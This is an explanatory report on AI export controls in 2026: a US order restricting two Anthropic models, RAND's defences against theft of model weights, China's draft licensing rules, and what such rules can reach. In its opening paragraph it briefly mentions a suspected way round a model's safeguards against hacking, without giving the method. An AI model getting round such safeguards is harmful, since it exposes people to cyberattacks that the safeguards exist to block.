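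In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic, which believed the government was worried about a way round the safeguards against hacking, shut both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order 18 days later, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. It could have prevented distillation while in force.

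Other proposals aim to prevent theft. In 2024 the think tank RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and described five levels of security against them. Some of its defences work because weights are large. If a lab lets only 5 gigabytes of data leave its network each day, copying the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V3's weights takes more than four months. That limit wouldn't stop an idea like GRPO from leaving, because its formula fits in a text message and an employee can remember it.

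Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in his essay *Situational Awareness* that China's most likely way to stay competitive was to obtain training methods that labs had protected poorly. He wanted labs to vet staff strictly and do their most sensitive research in secure facilities, with government help. Such measures would probably protect a method's working details better than its general approach.

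A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go further and ban trade in AI technology and intellectual property between the United States and China in both directions. If applied strictly, it could also cut American developers off from Chinese methods.

### What can such rules reach?

| What a rival obtains | China's draft | American export rules |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | Exempt | Exempt |
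| An unpublished method | Licence, if it belongs to a covered model | Usually no licence |
| The weights of a closed model | Licence, if the model is covered | No general control since November 2026 |
| Newly released open weights | Automatic licence | Exempt |
| Use of a model over the internet | Not covered | Usually free, but restricted for two models in June 2026 |
| A method the rival works out itself | Not covered | Not covered |

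Export rules work best on transactions with a contract and a named buyer. A ministry can delay a takeover like that of Manus, or the installation of a model in a foreign data centre, and a company that ignores the ministry risks penalties. A conversation between two engineers leaves no such record. A lab that works out a rival's method from public hints imports nothing, so neither government has anything to license.

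Neither government can recall a published method. Thousands of people have copies of the GRPO paper, and American labs have built the algorithm into their own software. China's draft rule exempts public technology, which gives labs a reason to publish. ChinaTalk notes that a company with a nearly finished model could release it before the rule becomes final. Even after that, a lab that releases its weights publicly may face less paperwork than one that sells them to a single foreign customer.

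The draft could still delay new releases if officials stopped granting licences automatically. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it could stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now. A long delay would matter most for methods that outsiders cannot infer from a finished product, such as ways to keep a very large training run stable.

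Limits on compute seem to have a larger effect than any of these controls on ideas. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the November limits on renting computing power abroad cut it off completely, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that measures against distillation would affect Chinese labs sooner because they hinder post-training. He said the computing limits would hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. These are forecasts, and the limits are only weeks old.

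### The costs on each side

The main risk for China is losing foreign users. ChinaTalk says openness has won Chinese labs trust and customers around the world but reduced their revenue. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, so its future flagships would need licences for many deployments abroad. Chinese labs would also lose free help from other developers if they stopped releasing weights. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open models from both countries with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted. The best adapted versions often matched or beat the official models of similar size.

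Thorbecke thinks foreign users would lose more than the labs, because many start-ups and research institutions rely on Chinese models as an alternative to American ones. Shivam warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) that Indian companies that run DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models on their own computers could face uncertainty about future versions. They could keep the versions they have already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

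The June order showed some of the disruption that broader controls would cause American companies. Anthropic's American customers lost access too, because the company disabled the models for everyone instead of checking each user's nationality. Mondaq warns that customers may also have to find every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model. Controls on training methods would be harder still to follow, because a lab would have to decide which conversations among its own staff needed a licence. They could also drive foreign researchers to employers abroad.
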